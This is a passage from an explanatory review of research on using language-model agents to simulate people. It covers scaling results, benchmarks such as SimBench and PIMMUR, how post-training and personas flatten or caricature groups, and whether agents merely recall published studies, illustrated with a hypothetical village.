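The proposed explanations differ by task. With gambles, a person's attitude to risk can change between sessions. The study of patience examined how people's willingness to wait for rewards relates to their willingness to try unfamiliar options. Its participants were psychology students in Arizona, who may differ from the people in the training text. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), a problem people largely avoid. In the last task, the experimenters varied whether what worked in one game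 also worked in the next.

The table gives a mixed picture of these failures. For the tasks on forgetting and on different strategies, loss fell quite regularly with compute. The problem is that lower loss did not bring higher accuracy, which is not always a fault. Suppose 55 per cent of people accept a certain gamble:

When the true acceptance rate is 55 per cent, a model that gives acceptance a probability of 0.80 has an average loss of −0.55 ln 0.80 − 0.45 ln 0.20 ≈ 0.85. A model that gives it 0.55 has a loss of about 0.69. If each model predicts the choice it rates more likely, both are right 55 per cent of the time.

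The second model is much better for simulating a population because it reproduces the split, but this improvement can't be measured by accuracy. For the gambles and the study of patience, however, even the fall in loss was not statistically significant.

The evidence on related payouts is less clear than Ziems and colleagues suggest in their summary. Among the open models, more capable ones predicted the structured bandit better, with general ability explaining 36 per cent of the variation. The smaller controlled models may not have been able to detect the pattern. But when the team fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, the larger ones still had no significant advantage on this task.

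Psych-101 contains another bandit with related payouts, which the *Centaur* preprint calls "spatially correlated" and analyses with the same psychological model. Ziems and colleagues list it among the tasks with independent payouts. The task was one of their best in the controlled set, with an r² of 0.71, but general ability explained only 2 per cent of the variation among the open models. The two tasks give opposite results in each set of models, so it is too early to conclude that scale can't teach models how people handle related rewards.

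Results for unusual populations are similarly uneven. Psych-101 includes an experiment on people with amnesia and another on people with schizophrenia, and Ziems and colleagues suspect that such people are rare in the training text. General ability explained 6 per cent of the variation in the amnesia task but 47 per cent in the schizophrenia task, one of the highest figures for any experiment. Rarity may make people harder to simulate, but it isn't the only factor.

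### Larger chatbots are not always better

These results may not hold for post-trained models, which most simulations use. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared twelve models on 30 tests of how people think and act when their data or devices are at risk. Smaller OpenAI models averaged 60.3 for simulation quality, while larger ones averaged 56.5. Newer models were only modestly better than older ones, and no model was best at all three of attitudes, behaviour and coherence.

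One possible reason is that a more capable assistant knows better what people should do. It may have Ines choose a long, unique password when a real villager would reuse an animal's name. The tests covered only security and privacy, and the differences between models were small, but the results are a reason to compare models before paying for the largest one.

### From one person to a group

In every task in the scaling study, one person chooses from a short list. Ziems and colleagues chose this format because it lets them read a model's probabilities directly, and they left out interacting agents because designing the interaction would have complicated the comparison. Their results are therefore evidence that pretraining teaches models about people, but they don't show how the models would behave if each had to respond to what the others had just done.

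Small errors about individuals can grow in a group. Suppose each household in the village watches one neighbour. If the neighbour kept to the two-bucket limit yesterday, the household keeps to it today with probability 0.95. If the neighbour broke the limit, the probability is 0.20. The share of households that comply, *p*, settles where

*p* = 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.80. A model that puts the first probability at 0.90 is wrong by only five percentage points about one response, but in its village compliance settles at 67 per cent, 13 points too low. Errors can also cancel out, and an average score for single predictions doesn't reveal which will happen.

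A comparable study of interacting agents could reuse the 85 controlled models. It would need records of every move, and what each person knew at the time, from many human groups in the same situation, such as sharing a limited water supply. Because people in a group influence one another, ten moves from each of a hundred groups are much more informative than a thousand moves from one group. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the researchers would write each session as a transcript, as Psych-101 does, and measure the probability the model assigns to each permitted move.

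The researchers would then test each model in two ways. In one test, the model would predict the next move in a real group's history. In the other, it would play every member of a new group, so that its own earlier choices shaped what came next. They would run many such groups and compare the spread of outcomes, such as how often the well runs dry, with the spread among human groups. The rules, order of turns, memory and what each player can see would have to be the same for every model.

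If larger models predicted the next move better but the simulated wells still ran dry too often, the researchers could look for the step at which the simulated groups began to diverge from real ones. They could replace one simulated player at a time with a recording of a person's moves, or restart the simulation from different points in a real group's history.

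## Whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do

When people influence one another, the outcome depends on how much they differ as well as on what they think on average. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person joins a collective action once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold.

Suppose ten households in Ines's village resent a new water fee, and each will stop paying once enough others have stopped:

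| Village | Thresholds | Average | Households that stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Uniform | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the varied village, the household with a threshold of 0 stops paying even if no others have. The household with a threshold of 1 then stops too, and so on until nobody pays. In the uniform village, no household stops first, so they all keep paying. A simulation could therefore get the average household exactly right and still miss the revolt, because its households are too alike. It could also exaggerate a revolt, because if any four households in the uniform village stopped paying for some other reason, the remaining six would all follow.

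### Predicting how a group divides

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, meaning the share of a group that chose each answer. The questions come from 20 existing data sets with participants from more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. There are 7,167 tests on broad populations, such as American online workers, and 6,343 on narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

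The score uses the total variation distance, the measure that Park's company applies to its own simulations. In its simplest form, it is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers).

If 70 per cent of villagers would report a neighbour and the model predicts 90 per cent, its distance is 0.2. A guess of 50 per cent has the same distance, so the model scores 0, even though it predicted the right majority. Perfect predictions score 100. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole data set, because the simple formula would divide by zero when people split evenly.

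The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored worse than an even split would have. Giving Claude time to reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.46. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the leading models often did worse than an even split.

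These scores may overstate how well simulations perform, because of how the team questioned the models. For base models, the team used the probability of each answer. It asked post-trained models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. When it used the answer probabilities of post-trained models instead, every one it tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. A post-trained model can therefore state that a group is divided and yet give nearly the same answer each time it plays a member of that group. Agents in a simulated town usually make choices by playing individual residents.

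Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, but other tests provide some evidence on newer models. *CogGym* (2026) compares people and models on tests of cognition. On its text tasks, the distance between Claude Opus 4.7's answers and people's was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a human reference and 0.28 for random answers. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on economic games and personality questions. They found that general-purpose models predict the average response more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but still underestimate how much people differ.

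### What post-training does to disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They measured disagreement among people by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. The base models did better on more divisive questions, such as whether a household would cut back in a drought, where six in ten would.

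Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for ruling out an answer that people do give, whereas post-training gives it little reason to produce one that judges like less. In the most common form of post-training, a penalty for moving away from the base model limits the change. The ideal result is then

new odds = old odds × e^(*r*/*β*),

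where *r* is the extra reward for the preferred answer and *β* is the strength of the penalty. With invented figures:

The base model gives "cut back" a probability of 60 per cent, which is odds of 1.5. If *r*/*β* = 2, the new odds are 1.5 × 7.4 ≈ 11, or a probability of about 92 per cent.

A moderate preference for the responsible answer turns a six-to-four split into near-unanimity.

Averaged over all questions, post-training helped large models and harmed some small ones:

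| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |

In a statistical breakdown of the average effect, Hu and colleagues estimate that the loss of variety subtracted 1.74 points, while other effects of post-training added 6.46. They think the gain comes from better understanding of instructions and personas. Some of it may come from asking the post-trained models for percentages, an advantage the base models didn't have.

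### Flattened groups

Survey researchers had noticed the lack of variety earlier. In 2023, a team of political scientists had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 7,530 respondents to a long-running American election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were fairly close to the human ones. But the gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and of the other party varied less among simulated partisans (standard deviation 16.1) than among real ones (31.4). The simulation also exaggerated how much this gap had grown since 2012. A researcher who used the simulated data to plan a survey large enough to almost certainly detect that growth would recruit 33 people, when about 300 were needed.

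*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers that 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups in the United States gave in their own words with those of four chatbots from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. When the question was what it is like to belong to a group, the chatbots' answers for people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 played someone with impaired vision and gave an opinion on immigration, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

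All four chatbots also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to each question into five categories, a hundred answers from either GPT model tended to cover only three. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next piece of text, did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

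Wang and colleagues trace both faults to pretraining. Web pages rarely reveal who wrote them, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. This plausibly explains the outsider's view, and it would affect base models too. Their explanation for the lack of variety, that pretraining favours the likeliest text, is weaker, because the pretraining penalty is lowest when a model reproduces the whole spread of text. They tested only chatbots, so post-training could equally be responsible.

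Newer chatbots still simulate people who differ from one another less than real people do. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its predictions before people answered a set of new questions, and its simulated respondents agreed with one another more than the real ones did. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models a description of each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Within each party, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was between 41 and 91 per cent of the human figure.

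### Caricatures

Differences between groups, however, are often too large. In the same study, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real people's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the simulations. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

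*When Synthetic Users Fail* presents this as the opposite of flattening, but a simulation can have both faults at once. The variance of a population is the variance within its groups plus the variance between their averages. A simulation can shrink one part, inflate the other and still get the total right. A third version of the village shows why this matters:

| Village | Upstream households | Downstream households | Average | Variance | Stop paying |
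|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Divided | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 5 |

The two villages have the same average and variance. A household's location explains 3 per cent of the variance in the varied village and 88 per cent in the divided one. In the divided village, the revolt spreads to everyone upstream and then stops, because no household has a threshold of 4 or 5. Real groups contain people in between, such as conservatives with liberal views on one or two subjects. A simulation that leaves them out will tend to exaggerate polarisation and underestimate how far ideas spread between camps.

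Models don't exaggerate every difference, though. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the simulation predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested, but failed for ideology. In a pilot study on an earlier survey, it had predicted the direction of the ideological difference correctly on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected from guessing.

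### How a persona can make this worse

In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) suspected that detailed political personas turn agents into caricatures. At the University of Amsterdam, they simulated Twitter with 500 GPT-4o-mini agents, whose personas came from the same American election survey. A typical persona was a strong Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, loved scientists and hated Donald Trump. The agents read posts, shared them and decided whom to follow. Half of the posts in each feed came from accounts the agent followed, and an algorithm that favoured the opposing party chose the rest.

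Michailidis and Santos measured segregation with the E-I index:

(ties between parties − ties within parties) / (ties between parties + ties within parties)

The index runs from −1, when nobody follows anyone from the other party, to 1, when all ties cross party lines. Agents with full personas formed almost no cross-party ties. On the real Twitter, 20 to 33 per cent of partisans' ties crossed party lines, which corresponds to an index between −0.60 and −0.34.

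The researchers then removed the lists of loves and hates, next the party label, and finally the past vote, running each version ten times. Removing these statements only from the biographies that other agents could see made no significant difference. Removing them from the personas led to significantly more ties between Democrats and Republicans, although the agents were still described as liberal or conservative. Partisan agents also had a smaller advantage in reposts.

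Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats statements in a persona as instructions to follow. A survey respondent who rates scientists at 95 out of 100 may rarely think about scientists, but "You love scientists" is in the agent's prompt every time it chooses a post. Deleting such statements is a crude remedy because they are true of the respondent. A researcher who keeps deleting them until the network looks realistic has tuned the simulation to produce that result.

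Adding detail to personas can also distort a simulation if a model writes the detail. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. For others, a model added income and occupation, added political views and leisure interests as well, or wrote a free-form description of the person.

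The more of each persona's description the model wrote, the further the simulated votes in American presidential elections moved from the real ones. With Llama 3.1 70B and freely written descriptions, every simulated state voted Democratic in 2024. The simulated voters also moved left in 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the model's training text. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

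One possible reason is that the descriptions were full of words like "proud", "family" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. A village of such people would have few households bitter enough to have a threshold of 0. Most of the models leaned left, but one chatbot, Yi-34B, leaned strongly right, so the direction depends on the model.

Details from real people, by contrast, make agents more varied. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that on all four of its scales, agents given a person's survey answers varied more than agents given only demographic facts. Only the agents with survey answers reproduced how three characteristics combined to affect people's attitudes. These findings, like Jia and Sharma's, support the case for adding data about real people.

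### Base models, mixtures and stated percentages

People who think pretraining is enough can reply that the base model has the variety and post-training removes it. The SimBench results on divisive questions support this. But the best base model scored only 15.90 overall, so its more varied answers were often wrong.

Training on behavioural data may preserve variety while making answers more accurate. Centaur, a Llama base model fine-tuned on such data, scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for Meta's ordinary post-trained version. Centaur improved most on questions that divided people, whereas the post-trained version did best where people agreed. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on varied behavioural data can improve predictions of both individuals and how much they differ.

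Another proposal is to use several models in one simulation. For *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) made 25 copies of a small relative of Centaur and fine-tuned each on data from a different type of social-media user. The best copy scored 14.60 on SimBench, and a weighted mixture of the copies scored 17.08. But the team chose the weights to fit the SimBench answers, so the improvement might not carry over to new questions. When they chose weights to match only the most common human answer to each question, the mixture still scored 17.05. The higher score is therefore poor evidence that mixing models restored the full range of opinion.

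Mixing models could even divide the village. If one model nearly always pays the fee and another nearly always refuses, using each for half of the households gives an even split. But the households within each half are as uniform as before, and whether a household pays depends on which model it was given rather than on anything about the household.

A researcher could also ask the chatbot what percentage of people like Ines would stop paying, then draw her decision at random with that probability. This would keep more of the spread than having the model play Ines, but because each answer is drawn separately, she could refuse the fee on Monday and defend it on Tuesday. Correcting the spread one question at a time doesn't reproduce the relationships between people's answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that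 adjusting the answers within each party removed the excess gap between parties but left the correlations between questions well outside the human range.

### A test of variety

To find out whether a method restores variety, researchers would have to compare simulated people with real ones on the spread of answers within groups, the differences between groups and the correlations between answers. They would need questions and groups not used to choose the prompt, the weights or the mixture of models. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of demographic profiles, suggests measuring how much of the human variation on each question a profile explains, and checking whether the model's errors vary with that amount. If age and party explain little about who will refuse a fee, for example, agents with the same age and party should often differ on whether to refuse it.

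The standard should come from a second sample of people, because two human samples never match exactly. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) scores simulations of economic games in this way:

score = 100 × (*D*ᵣ − *D*) / (*D*ᵣ − *D*ₕ)

Here *D* is the simulation's distance from the human results, *D*ᵣ is the distance of an uninformed guess from those results, and *D*ₕ is the typical distance between two human samples. A score of 100 means the simulation is about as close to the human results as another group of people would be. The study tests its agents on new people playing under new rules, which is harder than filling in missing answers from a familiar survey.

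The same standard could apply to variety. In the study of partisan personas, the standard deviation within parties differed by at most 4 per cent between two human samples, and the share of variation explained by party differed by at most 20 per cent. If agents given only short personas came that close on new questions, prompting alone would be enough to reproduce human variety. If agents needed interviews or survey answers to come that close, the variety would depend on data about real people.

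## Whether the behaviour comes from the agents or from the experimenter

Suppose a rumour about the water committee spreads through Ines's simulated village until most households believe it. The model may have learned how people treat rumours, but the result could have other causes. If every prompt includes the line "You tend to believe whatever fits your existing opinions", the agents may only be following an instruction. Even with a neutral prompt, the set-up may resemble published studies of rumours closely enough that the model reproduces their usual result.

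Psychologists have the same problem with human participants. They use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. In Martin Orne's 1959 work on hypnosis, the effect he was studying appeared only in participants who could state his hypothesis. People may also behave differently because someone is watching, or give answers that make them look good. Psychologists therefore often hide the purpose of a study and ask participants afterwards what they thought it was about. Hiding the purpose from a language model is harder because its training text may include the original study and many discussions of it.

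### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measured how common these problems are. The team searched four databases for simulations in which language-model agents form a group, and found 576 studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. It checked them against six principles, whose initials make up the name:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
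| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep a record of earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot tell what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data from people | 36.1% |

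Only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six requirements. The share is low partly because there are so many requirements. If studies met each one independently of the others, multiplying the rates in the table gives only about 4 per cent that would meet all six. The team regards those rates as upper limits because some papers left out details it needed, and it excluded these gaps when it calculated each rate. Minimal-Control and Unawareness matter most for judging whether the behaviour comes from the agents or from the experimenter.

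To test Unawareness, the team gave each study's instructions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then told them to forget the instructions and name the phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 95 per cent for games about dividing a sum of money, 25 per cent for open-ended societies and 8 per cent for crowd movement.

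In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models such as GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8 per cent. The team concludes that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the papers changed along with the models, so the comparison doesn't prove it. Running the older models on all 576 studies would test the conclusion properly.

A correct guess about the study's topic also doesn't show that the model was taking the study into account while it played a villager. Some prompts make the topic obvious. For example, anyone who repeatedly has to decide whether to believe a news story could guess that the study is about misinformation.

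The test of Minimal-Control is less reliable. The same six models read each prompt together with the aim of the study and judged whether the prompt steered agents towards the result. On average they objected to 50.6 per cent of prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash to only 27 per cent. The team compared their verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa:

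kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa between human and model judgements was 0.49, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. If a person and a model each object to half of the prompts, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about three-quarters of them, compared with half by chance. The models often mistook ordinary personality traits for steering. The claim that about half of all prompts steer the agents is therefore a rough estimate.

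### Five simulations run again

PIMMUR also repeated five published simulations with the suspected fault removed. It chose studies that had released their code and that broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the results don't show how many of the 576 would fail. Most of the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

In a simulation of fake news, thirty agents discuss a false story for 20 rounds, and two of them have it from the start. The original prompt instructs each agent to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views, as humans often do. An average of 56 per cent of agents believed the story at the end with this instruction, compared with 33 per cent without it. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while the others often asked for independent verification. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about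 hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run without the instruction ended within five rounds with no agent believing it.

Much of the belief therefore came from the prompt. But the team had no human figure for comparison, and real people do show confirmation bias, so the more sceptical village may be less realistic.

According to Fritz Heider's balance theory, relationships among three people tend towards balanced patterns, in which the enemy of an enemy is a friend. In the original simulation, an agent read in its prompt which opinions within the group were positive and which were negative, then had to say whether its own opinion of one of the others would now be positive or negative. When the PIMMUR team gave the agents personalities and had them work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced triads fell from 61 to 34 per cent.

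The team infers that the original agents were reproducing Heider's theory, which some of them cited in their reasoning. But the new version also gave the agents less information. If Ines doesn't know that Tomas and Rosa have fallen out, she has no reason to take sides, whether or not the model can reproduce Heider's theory. The measure of opinions also changed, from a one-word answer to a software score for the tone of a written description. In a comparison that introduced the changes in stages, conversation alone made almost no difference. The fall was 14 percentage points with personalities and 26 with hidden relationships. If each stage included the previous ones, personalities account for about half of the fall.

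The agents also kept some tendency towards balance. Three agents can like or dislike one another in 64 ways, and the simulation started equally often from each. Only five of these (8 per cent) are balanced by the study's definition, so 34 per cent is still a large increase. The increase may reflect friendliness more than balance, because three mutual friends count as a balanced triad and the agents in the new version tended to stay friends with both sides of a quarrel.

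In a version of telephone, the children's game known for distorting messages, 15 agents pass on a message in turn. The original prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message lost its original meaning faster, and the team found no statistically significant difference between this rate and that of agents told to be inaccurate. The accuracy had come from the instruction rather than from the model's default behaviour.

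**Conformity.** The original study gives a model a question and a list of other agents' answers, to see whether it changes its mind. The PIMMUR team replaced the list with a conversation among agents, some of which it had told to favour a particular answer. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high in the original, as they would be if models switched 40 per cent of the time rather than 30. This may be because the model recognised the experiment, but a list of eight opinions is also stronger evidence than a short chat. A plain list isn't necessarily unrealistic either, since participants in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments heard the others give their answers aloud.

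In the last simulation, agents join a network one at a time and choose up to three friends. The original shows each newcomer how many friends everyone already has, which hints at the theory that popular people attract more friends. In the new version, a newcomer instead chats with every member, writes a one-sentence impression of each, and uses these impressions to choose. A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest. The friend counts in both versions fitted a power law, in which the share of agents with *k* friends falls roughly as *k*^(−α). The exponent α was 1.90 in the original and 2.13 in the new version, too close to tell apart. At either value, doubling the number of friends reduces the share of agents to about a quarter.

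This result favours the social prior, because the pattern appeared without the hint. It also removed the need to shuffle names, which the researchers had to do in the original because the model preferred some of them. But networks of 300 agents are too small to rule out other lopsided distributions. The cause may also differ from the one in humans, because if every newcomer runs on the same model, they may all favour the same few people.

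### Conventions, invented or remembered

The best-known dispute over recognition concerns *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in *Science Advances* in 2025. In each round, they paired agents at random and had both agents in a pair pick a name from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent's prompt listed its own earlier rounds and described a game with one partner, without mentioning a wider population. The whole population still came to use the same name.

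Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the convergence may not be spontaneous. The program cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that last produced a match, which makes further matches on that name more likely. They also think the models may have learned the game in training. They gave its description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that play would converge, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg argue that we can't tell from the outcome whether an agent is recalling how such games end or adapting as people do, because both would produce the same behaviour.

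Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in a *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models whether the prompt described a game with one player or a population, and every answer was one player. In a population, the advice to repeat a successful choice would prevent agreement:

Ines and Tomas match on F, while Rosa and Luis match on J. If all four keep using the name that worked, Ines and Rosa will fail to match every time they meet, and the village will never agree on one name.

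The agents must therefore have changed their choices in response to failures. In other runs, a small group that always used a different name could overturn an established convention. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned a convention even without such a group. Neither would happen if the agents were just following a remembered plan to agree on a name and keep it.

The reply is convincing on this point, but it doesn't show that the agents adapt as people do. Agreement alone is weak evidence of either social knowledge or recall, because much simpler agents also reach it. In the standard naming game, an agent adds any unfamiliar name it hears to its list, and after a match it keeps only the matching name. Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated 10,000 populations that followed this kind of rule.

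When the agents could choose between the names Q and M, they settled on M in all 40 runs. They also chose X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. With F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, which is consistent with chance. A bias like the one towards M can arise even if agents have no preference on their first move. For example, they might give up Q slightly more readily than M after a failure, and the difference would build up over many meetings. Nothing in the research on coordination games implies that M should win, so recall of that research is a poor explanation. But there is no reason to expect a group of people to choose M every time either, and Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the bias as apparently specific to language models.

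### Results that were not in the training text

GPT-4's success with the unpublished experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' test can't be due to recall, because the results hadn't been published when its training ended. The model could still have relied on similar published findings, as an expert forecaster would. The later report on that project, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and confirms the success with unpublished studies. Overall, the predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but they overestimated the size of effects. On 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

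*Automated social science* instead asked a model directly to predict the results of the paper's simulations. In simulated auctions, the final prices closely matched auction theory, but the model's direct predictions of those prices were inaccurate, so the agents were probably not reciting an answer. However, the prices that theory predicts are fairly easy to reproduce, since bidders who simply drop out at their own limit will often produce them.

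### Nearly a million new games

Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that is certainly not in their training text. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) had people and agents play many such games. They began with the published 11-to-20 game that Anthis and colleagues cite, in which players get the amount they ask for, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent.

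Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, which economists call level 0 reasoning. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19 (level 1), someone who expects 19 asks for 18 (level 2), and so on. Of the 108 students in the original study, 32 per cent asked for 17 and 30 per cent for 18. GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87 per cent of runs.

Manning and Horton wrote ten personas, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and found the mixture that best matched the students, which reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 2.7 to 0.3. They then tested the same mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs, where the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

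For comparison, they fitted mixtures of personas unrelated to reasoning. Agents told always to pick a certain number matched the original game perfectly, but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A mixture of historical figures, which was 89 per cent Julius Caesar, hardly helped even on the original. A prompt can therefore make agents match known data without making them better at predicting behaviour in other games.

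Months after building the agents, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the payoffs and the rule for the bonus. In some, for example, both players get a bonus if their numbers add up to an even total. They drew 1,500 games at random, registered the agents' predictions, and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. The table shows how much more probability the agents gave to the choices people made than each alternative did, on average:

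| Alternative | Advantage of the agents with personas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard model of how far ahead people think | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone | 1.38 times |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 times |

Dividing the last figure by the first gives 1.22 / 1.54 ≈ 0.79, so plain GPT-4o gave people's choices about a fifth less probability than guessing did, even though Manning and Horton mixed 20 per cent random play into its predictions to reduce the penalty for choices it had ruled out. The two theoretical models also did worse than guessing. The modest 1.22 advantage over guessing is therefore the most informative figure.

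The games were new, so the agents with personas could not have recalled their results. But their prompts explained levels of reasoning, which largely revealed what the study was about. Telling the model which theory to apply improved its predictions of human behaviour here, but the same prompts would be a serious fault in a study claiming that levels of reasoning emerge spontaneously. The experiment also gives little support to the view that pretraining is enough, because the improvement depended on an economic theory and on data from the 108 students. However, GPT-4o is an old, post-trained model, and a current one might play better without help.

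### Whether recognising a study must spoil it

A model can have information about a study without using it. GPT-4o chose 19 in the 11-to-20 game even though data on the game had been public since 2012. The same happened in Horton and colleagues' games about dividing money. But Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall may well be a problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models gave published research as the basis for their choices. Neither a model's explanation of its choice nor its ability to name the game is very reliable evidence that it relied on recall.

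Models learn about people and about studies of people from the same text, so the two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate. A novel about a feud and an experiment on feuds can both teach a model that people take sides. If the experiment's finding holds in Ines's village, an agent that relies on it will behave realistically.

This becomes a problem when the finding doesn't carry over to the simulated case. In a well-known study from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres fined parents for arriving late, more parents came late. A model that treats the village's water fine as a similar case may have households draw more water. That could be right if the fine is small and people had previously kept to the limit out of guilt, but it would probably be wrong if the fine were a week's income.

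Real people know some social science as well. Barrie and Törnberg cite Carter and Irons's finding that economics students were more likely than others to play as game theory predicts, although students who already think that way may be more likely to choose economics. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that social science concepts become part of the practices they describe. A simulated investor should therefore probably know what a bubble is. But the model that plays Ines can quote Heider, whom she has never heard of.

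### Keeping the facts and changing the wording

To find out whether recognition changes the behaviour, researchers would have to disguise a study without removing information. The simulation of friends and enemies could have three versions:

| Version | What Ines's prompt says |
|---|---|
| Textbook | Tomas has a negative opinion of Rosa, and Rosa has a negative opinion of Tomas. |
| Everyday | Tomas and Rosa can't stand each other, and each crosses the road to avoid the other. |
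| Hidden | Nothing about how Tomas and Rosa get on. |

The textbook and everyday versions give Ines much the same information, but only the textbook version resembles a test of Heider's theory. To check that the disguise works, researchers would ask separate copies of the model to name the study. They would also give all three versions to human participants. If agents produce fewer balanced triads in the everyday version than in the textbook version, and people don't, the likely cause is that the agents recognised the study. If the number of balanced triads falls only in the hidden version, the agents in the PIMMUR reproduction may have lacked information.

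Researchers could also add a false hypothesis to some prompts, for instance that the researchers expect villagers to stay friends with both sides. Agents that follow the stated expectation would then move away from balance. Giving people the same hint would show whether the agents follow it more than people do.

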